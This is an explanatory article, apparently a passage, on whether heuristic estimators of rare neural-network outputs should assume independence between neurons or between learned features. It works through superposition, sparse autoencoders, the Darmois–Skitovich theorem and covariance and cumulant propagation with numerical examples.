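# Neurons or learned features: where should a heuristic estimator of neural network behaviour assume independence?

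## What is a heuristic estimator, and why does it matter which variables it treats as independent?

A heuristic estimator is a procedure that gives a best guess at a well-defined quantity that would take too much computation to find exactly. It starts from default assumptions about how the parts of a problem relate to each other, and revises its guess when someone supplies an argument that the defaults miss something. Here the quantities to estimate describe neural networks, such as how often a network produces a particular output when its inputs come from a known distribution. The main default is that quantities with no known connection are independent. An estimator could apply this default to a network's individual neurons or to its learned features, which are directions in the network's internal state that each seem to carry a single piece of information. These two assumptions generally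 contradict each other and can lead to very different estimates.

### Why sampling is not enough

The usual way to estimate how often a network does something is Monte Carlo sampling, which means running the network on random inputs and counting. This works well for common outputs but breaks down for very rare ones. If the true probability is p, an estimate from N samples has a mean squared error of p(1 − p)/N, or about p/N when p is small. Guessing zero without running the network has a squared error of p², which is smaller once p drops below roughly 1/N. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (an MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is the simplest kind of neural network).

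*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) defines low probability estimation as the task of estimating how likely a model is to produce a rare output. Wu and Hilton worry that a change in the inputs can make such an output much more likely than it was in testing. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues) also notes that a model that receives billions of queries a day will display even its rare worst behaviours; a one-in-a-billion failure would occur daily.

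Much of the work on heuristic estimators comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation concerned with catastrophic failures of AI systems. In a research update, ARC imagines a network M and a second network C that returns 1 if M's output is catastrophic and 0 otherwise. The average of C(M(x)) over inputs x is a definite number, but sampling will almost always estimate it as zero. Developers commonly reduce such risks by adversarial training, in which they search for inputs that make a model misbehave and train it on them. ARC's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024) points out deficiencies in that approach and presents methods that do not depend on finding a bad input. By 2025 ARC had settled on a more concrete goal, which its *Competing with sampling* describes as outperforming random sampling at understanding what networks output. In its 2026 agenda,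 ARC goes further and hopes to train a model until the estimated frequency of catastrophe is acceptably small. This plan needs accurate estimates of very small numbers, so it matters which errors the default assumptions introduce.

### The presumption of independence

Suppose someone wants the average of a product, E[XY], and knows the averages E[X] and E[Y] but nothing about how X and Y relate. Under the presumption of independence, they assume by default that E[XY] = E[X]E[Y]. Mathematicians habitually reason this way, and Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, asked whether one could turn the habit into a precise procedure. They credit the mathematician Terence Tao with stating the principle in much the same form.

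Their opening example concerns twin primes, pairs such as 11 and 13 that differ by two. A random integer up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" were independent, both would hold with probability about 1/(ln N)², which gives about N/(ln N)² twin pairs below N. Nobody has proved that this is close to the truth. The estimate is defeasible, meaning that a further argument may overturn it. For example, if x is an odd prime then x + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. Together, all known corrections raise the estimate by about 30 per cent.

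The same reasoning applied to x and x + 1 again predicts about N/(ln N)² prime pairs, but this estimate is completely wrong because one of two consecutive integers is always even. The presumption of independence gives the same answer in a case where it nearly works and in a case where it fails, and only an argument about divisibility distinguishes the two.

Christiano and colleagues therefore define a heuristic estimator as an efficient program that takes a formal expression for the quantity and a set of arguments π₁, …, πₙ about it, and returns a number. They compare it with a proof verifier, which checks a purported proof and gives no verdict on a statement until it receives a valid one. A heuristic estimator always returns a best guess, even with no arguments. ARC's research update gives the example of estimating the sum of the sixth decimal digits of the twenty square roots from √101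 to √120. With no arguments, the estimate for each digit is 4.5, the average of 0 to 9, so the total is 90. A calculation showing that the digit for √101 is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5, and another showing that the digit for √102 is 4 brings it back to 90.

Christiano and colleagues list six properties that a good heuristic estimator should have. Among them, the estimate for a sum should equal the sum of the estimates, a proof that a quantity is at least zero should keep its estimate at least zero, and irrelevant arguments should not change the estimate. They knew of no estimator with all six. They also expect that a valid argument will sometimes make an estimate worse. Suppose that A, B and C are each +1 or −1 and there is no reason to favour either sign, so the estimate for A + B + C is 0. A proof that A = 1 raises the estimate to 1. If B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1, so the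 proof has increased the estimate's error from 1 to 2.

### The choice of variables

The simplest estimator treats all intermediate values in a calculation as independent of one another. Christiano and colleagues try this on a small logic circuit with three random input bits. The circuit returns 1 when exactly one of two AND gates is on. Treating gates as independent gives each AND gate a probability of 3/8, and the circuit a probability of (3/8)(5/8) + (5/8)(3/8) = 30/64, or about 0.47. The true value is 2/8. The estimate is wrong because the AND gates share an input and so tend to switch on together. One remedy is to track how pairs of values vary together. In one of their constructions, an argument is a list of pairs whose covariance the estimator should track, and the estimator treats all other pairs as uncorrelated. Covariance propagation extends this to every pair.

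Another remedy is to choose different variables to treat as independent. For example, fifteen frictionless billiard balls might start at random places on the left half of a table and move at one metre per second in random directions. Sixty numbers describe the balls at any moment, with two for each ball's position and two for its velocity. An estimator could treat all sixty as independent, but Christiano and colleagues prefer to treat the balls as independent of one another while keeping each ball's position and velocity together, which reduces a 60-dimensional problem to a 4-dimensional one. This makes it easy enough to predict that within twenty seconds each ball will be almost equally likely to be on either half.

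Even this better assumption fails at long times. The balls might all start out moving almost straight up and down in the left half, far enough apart never to collide, and so stay there. The probability that they stay there for a time t is very small and shrinks roughly as 1/t¹⁵. But the estimator's predicted bias towards the left shrinks exponentially, which is much faster, so most of the true bias eventually comes from this possibility, which the estimator neglects. An independence assumption can work very well for ordinary purposes and still be badly wrong about small probabilities, the quantities that low probability estimation is meant to predict.

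In the billiard-ball example, the estimator chooses how to group variables that came with the problem. An estimator can also build new variables from old ones, and an example with two coins shows the danger of doing so. Let X and Y be independent fair coins scored 0 or 1, and let S = X + Y and D = X − Y. Each row of the table has probability 1/4.

| X | Y | S = X + Y | D = X − Y |
|---|---|---|---|
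| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

The pair (S, D) carries the same information as (X, Y), since either pair determines the other. S and D are uncorrelated, because their covariance is Var(X) − Var(Y) = 0, but they are dependent, because a sum of 2 forces a difference of 0. A product model, which is a probability model that treats the chosen coordinates as independent, is exactly right for X and Y but wrong for S and D. Applied to S and D, it gives the impossible combination S = 2, D = 1 a probability of 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16. It correctly gives E[SD] = 0, but it gives E[S²D²] = 3/4 when the true value is 1/2.

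Errors of this sort multiply. The combination S = 2, D = 0 has a true probability of 1/4, but the product model for S and D gives 1/8, which is too small by a factor of two. For an event that requires this combination in each of twenty separate pairs of coins, the estimate is too small by a factor of 2²⁰, or about a million.

The problem arises because the coins don't follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve). If X and Y were independent Gaussian variables with equal variances, S and D would also be independent, and either choice of coordinates would work.

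### Neurons

An MLP alternates linear and nonlinear stages. A linear stage multiplies a list of numbers by a matrix of weights, so each new number is a weighted sum of the old ones. A nonlinear stage then applies a fixed activation function to each number separately. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. A layer's numbers for a given input form its activation vector, a point in a space with one dimension per number. A neuron is one of the coordinates on which the activation function acts, and together these coordinates make up the neuron basis.

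Language models use transformers, in which MLP layers alternate with attention layers that pass information between positions in a text. Each position has a vector, called the residual stream, that runs through the whole model. Every layer reads from this vector and adds its result to it. Apart from a normalising step, the layers read the vector through linear maps, and no activation function acts directly on its individual coordinates.

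The difference matters when choosing coordinates. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, explain it with word embeddings, the vectors a language model uses to represent words. If we multiply every embedding by an invertible matrix M, and multiply the weights that read the embeddings by M⁻¹ to compensate, the coordinates all change but the model's outputs stay the same. The original coordinates therefore had no special standing, and the same is true of the coordinates in any purely linear stage.

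The effect of an activation function depends on the coordinates in which it is applied. For example, ReLU turns the values (1, −1) of two neurons into (1, 0). The same two values can be described by their sum and difference, (0, 2). ReLU leaves (0, 2) unchanged, and converting back to neuron values gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). This gives an estimator a practical reason to work with neurons, because the average of ReLU(z) depends only on the distribution of that neuron's input z, regardless of the other neurons' values.

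### Features, superposition and sparse autoencoders

The architecture singles out certain coordinates, but information need not align with them. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. It is hard to see what single quantity such a neuron could measure.

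Elhage and colleagues describe activations in terms of features instead. A feature is a direction W in activation space with a strength x that varies from input to input, and an activation vector is a sum x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + … over the features present. They acknowledge that "feature" is hard to define satisfactorily. There may be more features than dimensions. In superposition, a network stores these features along directions that are not orthogonal. Other researchers had suggested this before, but Elhage and colleagues demonstrated it in small trained networks. They trained one network to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were active on most inputs, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When the features were sparse, meaning that each was zero on most inputs, the network stored additional ones, with some interference between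 them.

To recover features from a trained model, Bricken and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a method that other groups were exploring at about the same time. An SAE is a small network that approximates each activation vector x as

x ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

where b is a constant vector, the dᵢ are learned directions and the fᵢ(x) are their strengths. An encoder computes the strengths with a linear map followed by ReLU, and a decoder adds up the directions. Training penalises both the error of the approximation and the total strength, which pushes most strengths to zero on any given input. Bricken and colleagues applied SAEs to a layer of 512 neurons and learned dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 directions.

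A dictionary with more directions than dimensions is overcomplete. It is not strictly a basis, though it is often called a "feature basis", because a basis gives every vector exactly one set of coordinates. For example, if a dictionary for the plane contains the directions east, north and north-east, a step to the north-east can be written as a single component or as the sum of an east and a north component. The SAE's encoder produces one of many possible decompositions, and a different encoder might produce another.

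An estimator can also assume independence between variables that are neither neurons nor dictionary features. For example, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, which Wu and Hilton tested on small language models, assumes that two parts of a rescaled activation space are independent.

The coin example already shows the central difficulty. Let X and Y be the strengths of two features, and suppose that a layer stores them along diagonal directions, so that one neuron receives X + Y and the other X − Y before the activation function is applied. The neurons are dependent even though the features are independent. With two features in two neurons, a linear change of coordinates recovers X and Y exactly. But if the same two neurons store three features, no change of basis can give each feature its own coordinate.

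## Why does superposition make neurons dependent?

Two neurons become dependent when the same feature feeds both of them. If a layer stores many more features than it has neurons, some neurons must share features, and the resulting dependence can be large even when the covariance between the neurons is exactly zero.

### The linear feature model

Let x be the vector of values that a layer's neurons receive before the activation function acts. The linear feature model writes it, as before, as a sum of features:

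x = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₘvₘ

where vⱼ is the direction of feature j, with one coordinate per neuron, and aⱼ is its strength. Neuron i receives xᵢ = Σⱼ aⱼvⱼᵢ, a weighted sum of strengths. The version used here makes three assumptions: contributions add, each strength is zero on most inputs, and the strengths are independent of one another.

The first assumption has the most support. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) calls it the linear representation hypothesis and traces it to early work on word embeddings. In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) illustrate it by giving an image model pictures of an elephant, a pink ball, and the two together. The activation vectors for the first two pictures added up to roughly the vector for the third. Ten further examples showed the same additivity in the activations but not in the raw pixels. The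 test is small and addresses only whether contributions add.

Sparsity does not guarantee independence either. In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) assume that at most s features are on for any input. Once s features are on, all the others must be off, so the features are slightly dependent. ARC makes the third assumption explicitly in one of its proposed estimators, which draws each strength independently from its own distribution and adds up the results. Whether strengths in trained models are independent is an empirical question. For now, we will assume that they are exactly independent.

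### The covariance of the neurons

Subtracting averages gives x − E[x] = Σⱼ (aⱼ − E[aⱼ])vⱼ. The covariance matrix is the average of this vector times its own transpose, which is a double sum over pairs of features:

Cov(x) = Σⱼ Σₖ Cov(aⱼ, aₖ) vⱼvₖᵀ

Because the strengths are independent, every term with j ≠ k is zero, which leaves

Cov(x) = Σⱼ Var(aⱼ) vⱼvⱼᵀ

The covariance between neurons 1 and 2 is therefore Σⱼ Var(aⱼ)vⱼ₁vⱼ₂. A feature contributes a positive term if it pushes both neurons in the same direction and a negative term if it pushes them in opposite directions. These terms can cancel, so two neurons can share several features and still have zero covariance.

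### Three features in two neurons

The smallest good example has three features and two neurons, with the feature directions 120 degrees apart:

v₁ = (1, 0), v₂ = (−1/2, √3/2), v₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2)

Elhage and colleagues identify this equilateral triangle as the best way to store three equally important, equally sparse features in two dimensions. A network can recover feature 1 by computing ReLU(v₁·x), which equals ReLU(a₁ − a₂/2 − a₃/2). If only feature 2 is on, the sum is −1/2 and ReLU sets it to zero. The result is wrong only when feature 1 and another feature are on together, which seldom happens if features are sparse.

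Suppose each of the three features is on with probability 0.01, and let aᵢ be 1 when feature i is on and 0 when it is off. The first neuron receives x₁ = a₁ − a₂/2 − a₃/2 and the second receives x₂ = (√3/2)(a₂ − a₃). There are eight possible combinations of on and off features.

| Features on | Probability | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.970299 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.009801 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.009801 | −0.5 | 0.866 |
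| 3 | 0.009801 | −0.5 | −0.866 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.000099 | 0.5 | 0.866 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.000099 | 0.5 | −0.866 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.000099 | −1 | 0 |
| all three | 0.000001 | 0 | 0 |

Both neurons have mean zero because the three directions sum to zero. Each strength has variance 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099. The products v₁₁v₁₂, v₂₁v₂₂ and v₃₁v₃₂ are 0, −√3/4 and +√3/4, which sum to zero, so the neurons' covariance is zero. The squared first coordinates sum to 1 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 3/2, and the squared second coordinates sum to 0 + 3/4 + 3/4 = 3/2, so each neuron has variance 0.0099 × 3/2 = 0.01485 and a standard deviation of about 0.122. An estimator that used only means and covariances would treat the neurons as identical and unrelated.

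Suppose x₁ is below −0.4 and x₂ is above 0.8. Only the row with feature 2 on by itself meets both conditions, so the true probability is 0.009801. A product model for the neurons multiplies the probabilities of the two conditions. The first neuron is below −0.4 in three rows, with total probability 0.019701, and the second is above 0.8 in two rows, with total probability 0.0099. The product is 0.000195, about 50 times too low. Feature 2 causes both conditions in this event, but the product model treats them as independent. That assumption accounts for the whole error, because the estimate uses the exact distribution of each neuron.

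A Gaussian model with the correct means and covariances does much worse. The thresholds lie 3.3 and 6.6 standard deviations from the mean, which gives probabilities of about 5 × 10⁻⁴ and 2.6 × 10⁻¹¹. Uncorrelated Gaussian variables are independent, so the model multiplies these probabilities and estimates about 10⁻¹⁴ for an event that occurs on nearly one input in a hundred.

The product model can also overestimate a joint probability. No row of the table has both x₁ above 0.9 and x₂ above 0.8, because the first condition requires feature 1 to be on with the other two off, while the second requires feature 2 to be on. The true probability is therefore zero, but the product model gives 0.009801 × 0.0099, or about 10⁻⁴.

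| Model | x₁ < −0.4 and x₂ > 0.8 | x₁ > 0.9 and x₂ > 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0.0098 | 0 |
| Independent neurons | 0.000195 | 0.000097 |
| Gaussian with correct covariance | about 10⁻¹⁴ | about 2 × 10⁻²⁴ |
| Independent features | 0.0098 | 0 |

The Gaussian model gives nearly the right answer to the second question only because it assigns almost no probability to any value this far from the mean, including values that occur regularly. Assuming that the features are independent gives both answers exactly, because the example was built from independent features. The comparison therefore measures the error introduced by assuming independence among the neurons instead of the features.

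The false alarm would carry over to later layers. Suppose a neuron in the next layer computes ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − 1.7), where h₁ = ReLU(x₁) and h₂ = ReLU(x₂). The largest value of h₁ + h₂ is 0.5 + 0.866 = 1.366, so this neuron never switches on. An estimator that assumed independent neurons would predict that it switches on for about one input in 10,000. If that neuron triggered a catastrophe, the estimator would report a substantial risk when the true risk was zero.

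### Why zero covariance is not enough

In the triangle, x₂ is non-zero on about 2 per cent of all inputs, but on two thirds of those where x₁ is non-zero. Whenever x₂ is non-zero, so is x₁. The covariance is still zero, because feature 2 makes the product x₁x₂ negative and feature 3 makes it positive by the same amount. Squaring the values first prevents this cancellation. The average of x₁²x₂² is 0.00371, about 17 times the 0.01485² = 0.00022 that independence would give.

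Cumulants put this in general terms. They are a series of statistics that begins with the mean and the covariance, and Wu and colleagues describe those of third and higher order as measuring how far a distribution is from Gaussian, since they are all zero for a Gaussian. Two properties matter here. If two variables are independent, every cumulant that involves both of them is zero. And the cumulants of a sum of independent variables are sums over those variables, just as the covariance was. The fourth-order cumulant that takes neuron 1 twice and neuron 2 twice is

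κ(x₁, x₁, x₂, x₂) = Σⱼ κ₄(aⱼ) vⱼ₁² vⱼ₂²

where κ₄(aⱼ) is the fourth cumulant of a single strength. The directions now enter only as squares, so their signs cannot produce cancellation. For a feature that is on with probability p and strength 1, κ₄ = p(1 − p)[1 − 6p(1 − p)], which is positive whenever p is below about 0.21. If every feature is on less often than that, each shared feature adds to the total and none subtracts from it. A single shared feature makes the sum positive, and the neurons cannot be independent.

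### The Darmois–Skitovich theorem

The fourth-cumulant argument needs features that are on rarely enough. A theorem that Georges Darmois and V. P. Skitovich proved independently in 1953 removes this condition. Shimizu, Inazumi and colleagues (2011), in *DirectLiNGAM*, state it as follows. Let s₁, …, s_q be independent random variables, and form two weighted sums

y₁ = Σⱼ αⱼsⱼ and y₂ = Σⱼ βⱼsⱼ

If y₁ and y₂ are independent, then every sⱼ that enters both sums (αⱼβⱼ ≠ 0) is Gaussian. So a single shared non-Gaussian variable makes the two sums dependent, whatever the weights and however many other variables the sums include.

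In the linear feature model, the s variables are feature strengths and the two sums are neurons. A strength that is exactly zero on 99 per cent of inputs is not Gaussian, because a Gaussian variable with positive variance has zero probability of taking any particular value. Two neurons that share a sparse feature therefore cannot be exactly independent. The earlier two-coin example is a special case with sums X + Y and X − Y.

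*Cumulants in noncommutative probability II. Generalized Gaussian random variables* derives the theorem from two older results. For strengths whose cumulants all exist, the idea is fairly short. Independence of y₁ and y₂ forces every mixed cumulant to vanish, so for each order k,

Σⱼ κₖ(sⱼ) αⱼʳ βⱼᵏ⁻ʳ = 0 for r = 1, 2, …, k − 1

If the shared variables all have different ratios αⱼ/βⱼ, every κₖ(sⱼ) must be zero from some order onwards, because the number of equations grows with k while the number of variables stays fixed. Each sⱼ is then Gaussian by Marcinkiewicz's theorem, which states that a variable with only finitely many non-zero cumulants must be Gaussian. If several variables have the same ratio, the argument shows only that their weighted sum is Gaussian, but since they are independent, Cramér's theorem implies that each of them is Gaussian too. Zero covariance establishes little because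 it is only one of these equations, the one for k = 2.

The theorem covers any weighted sums, so it also limits what an estimator can gain by changing coordinates. Suppose a layer has n neurons and we replace the neuron basis with other linear coordinates. The n new coordinates can all be independent only if each non-Gaussian feature enters just one of them, which means it lies along one of the new axes. There are only n axes, so if these features lie along more than n different lines, no linear change of coordinates makes the coordinates independent. The triangle has three such lines in a plane, so rotating or stretching it can't make its two coordinates independent. The theorem also applies to larger parts of activation space, such as those that Quadratic Logit Decomposition treats as independent.

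Without superposition, neurons may still be dependent, but a linear change of coordinates removes the dependence. If there are n independent non-Gaussian features along n different lines that span the space, independent component analysis, a standard statistical method, can recover them from the activations. Shimizu and colleagues note that it leaves only their order, scale and sign undetermined.

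Superposition can leave neurons independent, as when two neurons represent four features along (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). Then x₁ = a₁ − a₂ and x₂ = a₃ − a₄, which have no features in common. This case matters because Elhage and colleagues found that their small networks favoured such opposite pairs over a wide range of sparsity. But the hidden layer in that experiment had no activation function, so nothing kept the pairs aligned with the neurons, and rotating them by 45 degrees makes the neurons dependent again. When they added a ReLU to the hidden layer, the features did align with neurons to some degree. Many neurons carried a single feature, though the number of features per neuron rose as the features became sparser.

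In a layer of n neurons, at most 2n feature directions can each align with a single neuron, because each neuron has only a positive and a negative direction. Bricken and colleagues studied a layer of 512 neurons, for which the limit is 1,024, and their largest dictionary had 131,072 directions. Some of those directions may not correspond to real features, but if more than 1,024 do, some features must be spread over several neurons, and those neurons are dependent.

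### Many weak features

The theorem rules out exact independence but does not determine how large the dependence is. *Stability of the Ghurye-Olkin Characterization of Vector Gaussian Distributions* (2024) studies an approximate version of a related theorem about sums of random vectors, and concludes that if the independence condition nearly holds, the variables are nearly Gaussian. A feature that contributes only a tiny part of a neuron's variation can count as nearly Gaussian, because it is almost constant on the scale of the neuron's fluctuations, and a constant is a Gaussian with zero variance.

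The central limit theorem is the main reason to think that treating neurons as independent may sometimes be reasonable. A sum of many independent contributions is approximately Gaussian if none of them dominates, and several such sums are approximately jointly Gaussian. If two neurons each mix thousands of weak features and have zero covariance, their joint distribution is close to an uncorrelated Gaussian, whose components are independent, so the neurons are nearly independent too.

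We can scale up the coin example to 10,000 features, each on with probability 0.01 and with strength 1 when on. Split the features into two halves, and let A and B be the numbers on in the first and second halves. One neuron receives A + B and the other receives A − B. Both have variance 99, and their covariance is zero. Every feature feeds both neurons, so by the theorem they are dependent. But after subtracting the means, the average product of their squares is less than 1 per cent above its value under independence. In the triangle, it was about 17 times the independent value.

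The table compares estimates of the probability that both neurons exceed their means by at least a given amount. The Gaussian column includes the usual half-unit correction for whole numbers.

| Both above the mean by at least | Truth | Independent neurons | Gaussian | Truth ÷ independent neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (2 standard deviations) | 0.0011 | 0.0007 | 0.0006 | about 1.6 |
| 50 (5 standard deviations) | 4 × 10⁻¹¹ | 7 × 10⁻¹³ | 1 × 10⁻¹³ | about 60 |
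| 100 (10 standard deviations) | 1.4 × 10⁻³¹ | 9 × 10⁻⁴¹ | 6 × 10⁻⁴⁷ | about 1.5 billion |

Mixing mostly moves the error into the tails rather than removing it. For ordinary values, either approximation would be accurate enough for most purposes. At ten standard deviations, treating the neurons as independent gives an estimate more than a billion times too low, even though it gets the means, variances, covariance and each neuron's own distribution exactly right.

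The reason is the same as in the triangle. Both neurons can be 100 above their means because of one very unusual event, in which A is about 150 instead of its usual 50 while B stays near its usual value. The product model treats the extreme sum and the extreme difference as two separate events and multiplies their probabilities. For Gaussian variables the two calculations agree exactly, because a deviation of t has exponent t²/99 in A and t²/198 in each of the sum and the difference, which add up to t²/99. Counts of rare features have heavier upper tails than a Gaussian, so the agreement breaks down as t grows.

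How many features count as "many" depends on how sparse they are. For m equally strong features, the excess in the average product of squares is roughly 1/(mp), where mp is the average number of features on at a time. Here that number is about 100, so the excess is about 1 per cent. A hundred features at the same sparsity would be far too few, because only about one would be on at a time and the excess would be about 95 per cent.

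The central limit theorem also requires that no single feature dominates, and a strong feature can violate this while being too rare to notice. ARC gives the example of a "lethality" feature, which might be very useful for predicting catastrophic behaviour but almost useless for modelling typical inputs. Suppose we give the first neuron in the last example an extra feature of strength 100 that is on for one input in a billion. This raises the neuron's variance only from 99 to about 99.00001, but it raises the probability that the neuron exceeds its mean by 100 or more from about 6 × 10⁻¹⁹ to about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰, a factor of nearly a billion.

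## When does treating neurons as nearly independent work?

Treating neurons as nearly independent works well in wide, fairly shallow networks with random weights. Each neuron combines many small contributions, and does so differently from every other neuron. An estimator can ignore most of the dependence between neurons, make small corrections for the rest, and predict average outputs more accurately than sampling does with the same amount of compute. Training can make this approximation fail by aligning weak effects in many neurons, so that a later neuron adds them up.

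### Propagating means and covariances

Christiano and colleagues describe the basic methods for arithmetic circuits, which are calculations built from additions and multiplications. The inputs are independent Gaussian variables with mean 0 and variance 1. Mean propagation goes through the circuit in order and keeps only an estimated mean for each step. For a sum, it adds the means, which is always correct. For a product, it multiplies the two means, presuming that the factors are independent.

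In the product (z₁ + z₂)(1 + z₂), where z₁ and z₂ are inputs, the factors have means 0 and 1, so mean propagation estimates 0. The true mean is 1, because expanding the product gives a term z₂², whose mean is 1.

Covariance propagation also keeps a variance for every step and a covariance for every pair of steps. For a sum a + b, the covariance with any other value c is Cov(a, c) + Cov(b, c). For a product ab, the rules are

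E[ab] = E[a]E[b] + Cov(a, b)

Cov(ab, c) ≈ E[a]Cov(b, c) + E[b]Cov(a, c)

The first rule is exact, but the second is a guess that is right if the third-order cumulant of a, b and c is zero, as it is for Gaussian variables. In the example, both factors contain z₂, so their covariance is 1 and the estimate is 0 × 1 + 1 = 1, which is correct.

Covariance propagation therefore still makes a default assumption, but at a higher order. It allows pairs of values to be related and assumes that three values have no joint interaction beyond their pairwise ones. Cumulant propagation extends this by tracking cumulants up to a chosen order and setting the rest to zero. Christiano and colleagues found covariance propagation often much more reasonable than mean propagation on small random circuits and shallow neural networks, though they gave no figures. They also note that it is easy to construct circuits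 on which covariance propagation does worse than no estimate at all.

### A ReLU layer by hand

In a neural network, a linear stage with weight matrix W turns a mean vector μ and covariance matrix Σ into Wμ and WΣWᵀ. This step is exact. The activation function is harder, and the usual approach is to pretend that its inputs are jointly Gaussian. Wright, Nakahira and Moura (2024), in *An Analytic Solution to Covariance Propagation in Neural Networks*, derived formulas for this case. If z is Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then

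E[ReLU(z)] = μΦ(μ/σ) + σφ(μ/σ)

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve and Φ is the area under it to the left of a point. The covariance of two ReLU outputs is an infinite series in the correlation ρ of their inputs. When both inputs have mean 0 and variance 1, the series begins

Cov = ρ/4 + ρ²/(4π) + ρ⁴/(48π) + …

Suppose x₁ and x₂ are independent standard Gaussian inputs. Two neurons receive z₁ = x₁ and z₂ = 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂, and output h₁ = ReLU(z₁) and h₂ = ReLU(z₂). A neuron in the next layer outputs r = ReLU(h₁ − h₂), and we want the mean of r.

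1. Both z₁ and z₂ have mean 0 and variance 1, and their covariance is 0.6.
2. After the first ReLU, each output has mean 1/√(2π) = 0.399 and variance 1/2 − 1/(2π) = 0.341. The first three terms of the series are 0.150, 0.029 and 0.001, which give a covariance of about 0.180.
3. The difference h₁ − h₂ has mean 0 and variance 0.341 + 0.341 − 2 × 0.180 = 0.322, so its standard deviation is 0.568.
4. If the difference were Gaussian, the mean of r would be 0.568 × 0.399 = 0.227.

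An estimator that treated h₁ and h₂ as independent would drop the covariance in the third step. In this small example we can also find the exact answer.

| Method | Variance of h₁ − h₂ | Mean of r |
|---|---|---|
| Means only | not tracked | 0 |
| Means and variances, neurons independent | 0.682 | 0.329 |
| Covariance from the first term of the series | 0.382 | 0.246 |
| Full covariance | 0.322 | 0.227 |
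| Exact | 0.322 | 0.178 |

Assuming independence gives an estimate 85 per cent too high, and using the full covariance reduces the error to 27 per cent. The remaining error arises because h₁ − h₂ is not Gaussian. It is exactly zero whenever z₁ and z₂ are both negative, which happens for about 35 per cent of inputs. This error comes from the third and higher cumulants, so more accurate means and covariances cannot remove it.

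### Where the choice of coordinates matters

A full covariance matrix does not favour any set of linear coordinates. Suppose we multiply a layer's activations by an invertible matrix M and the weights that read them by M⁻¹, as with the word embeddings earlier. The activations' covariance becomes MΣMᵀ, and the covariance in the next layer is

(WM⁻¹)(MΣMᵀ)(WM⁻¹)ᵀ = WΣWᵀ

which is the same as before. The Gaussian assumption is equally indifferent, since a linear transformation of a Gaussian distribution is another Gaussian. Higher cumulants also transform consistently, with one factor of M for each index. As long as an estimator keeps every entry up to the order it tracks, it makes no choice between neurons and other linear coordinates during a linear stage.

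The neuron basis matters at the activation function, which acts on each neuron separately. It also matters when an estimator saves work by dropping the covariances between different neurons. In the worked example, z₁ and z₂ each have variance 1, and their covariance is 0.6. Their sum and difference have variances 3.2 and 0.8 and covariance 0. An estimator that ignores covariances loses nothing if it works with the sum and difference, but if it works with z₁ and z₂, it gets a variance of 2 for both the sum and the difference.

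Dropping only some of the covariances can lead to contradictions. Christiano and colleagues give an example with three variables X, Y and Z, each with variance 1. X and Y have covariance 0.9, and so do Y and Z, but the estimator doesn't track the covariance of X and Z and assumes it is zero. It then estimates the variance of X − 2Y + Z as 6 − 3.6 − 3.6 = −1.2, but a variance can't be negative. Independence was a poor default for X and Z because their covariances with Y imply that they are probably related. A better guess for the missing covariance is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which gives a variance of 0.42.

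Tracking every covariance prevents this failure, but similar ones occur at higher orders. In another of their examples, X has mean 0, variance 1, fourth cumulant 100, and third and fifth cumulants of zero. The estimator does not track the sixth cumulant, so it sets it to zero. It therefore estimates the mean of X⁴ as 103 and the mean of X⁶ as 1,515. This makes its estimate for the mean of (100X − X³)² equal to 10,000 − 20,600 + 1,515 = −9,085, which is impossible because a square cannot have a negative mean. Sparse features have cumulants of this size. A feature that is on for 1 per cent of inputs, rescaled to have variance 1, has a fourth cumulant of about 95 and a sixth of about 7,300. Setting high-order cumulants to zero is reasonable only if they are small, and for a single sparse feature they grow with the order.

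### Wide random networks

In a wide random network, the joint cumulants of the neurons become small. Wu and colleagues studied MLPs with n neurons per layer and weights drawn independently from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 2/n, a common starting point for training. The inputs are independent standard Gaussians. The estimator is given the weights of one particular network and predicts its average output over these inputs. Much of the theory of random networks instead fixes the input and averages over the weights.

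In the first layer, the covariance of neurons i and j is Σₖ WᵢₖWⱼₖ, a sum of n products with random signs, each about 2/n in size. The sum is typically about 2/√n, while each neuron's variance is about 2, so the correlation is about 1/√n, or 0.06 at a width of 256. Wu and colleagues use the same 1/√n scale for covariances between different neurons in later layers. Their analysis, which assumes polynomial activation functions, also shows that the fourth-order cumulant in which two neurons each appear twice is of order 1/n. The same cumulant revealed the dependence in the three-feature example, so that form of dependence also shrinks with width.

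The method is a version of cumulant propagation that tracks cumulants up to a chosen order K. With K = 2, it is covariance propagation. It starts from the input's cumulants, which are all zero except for the variances. At each linear stage, it multiplies every table of cumulants by the weight matrix, once for each index. At each activation function, it expands the function in Hermite polynomials, which suit nearly Gaussian inputs, and calculates the new cumulants from the largest terms. The estimate is the mean at the last layer.

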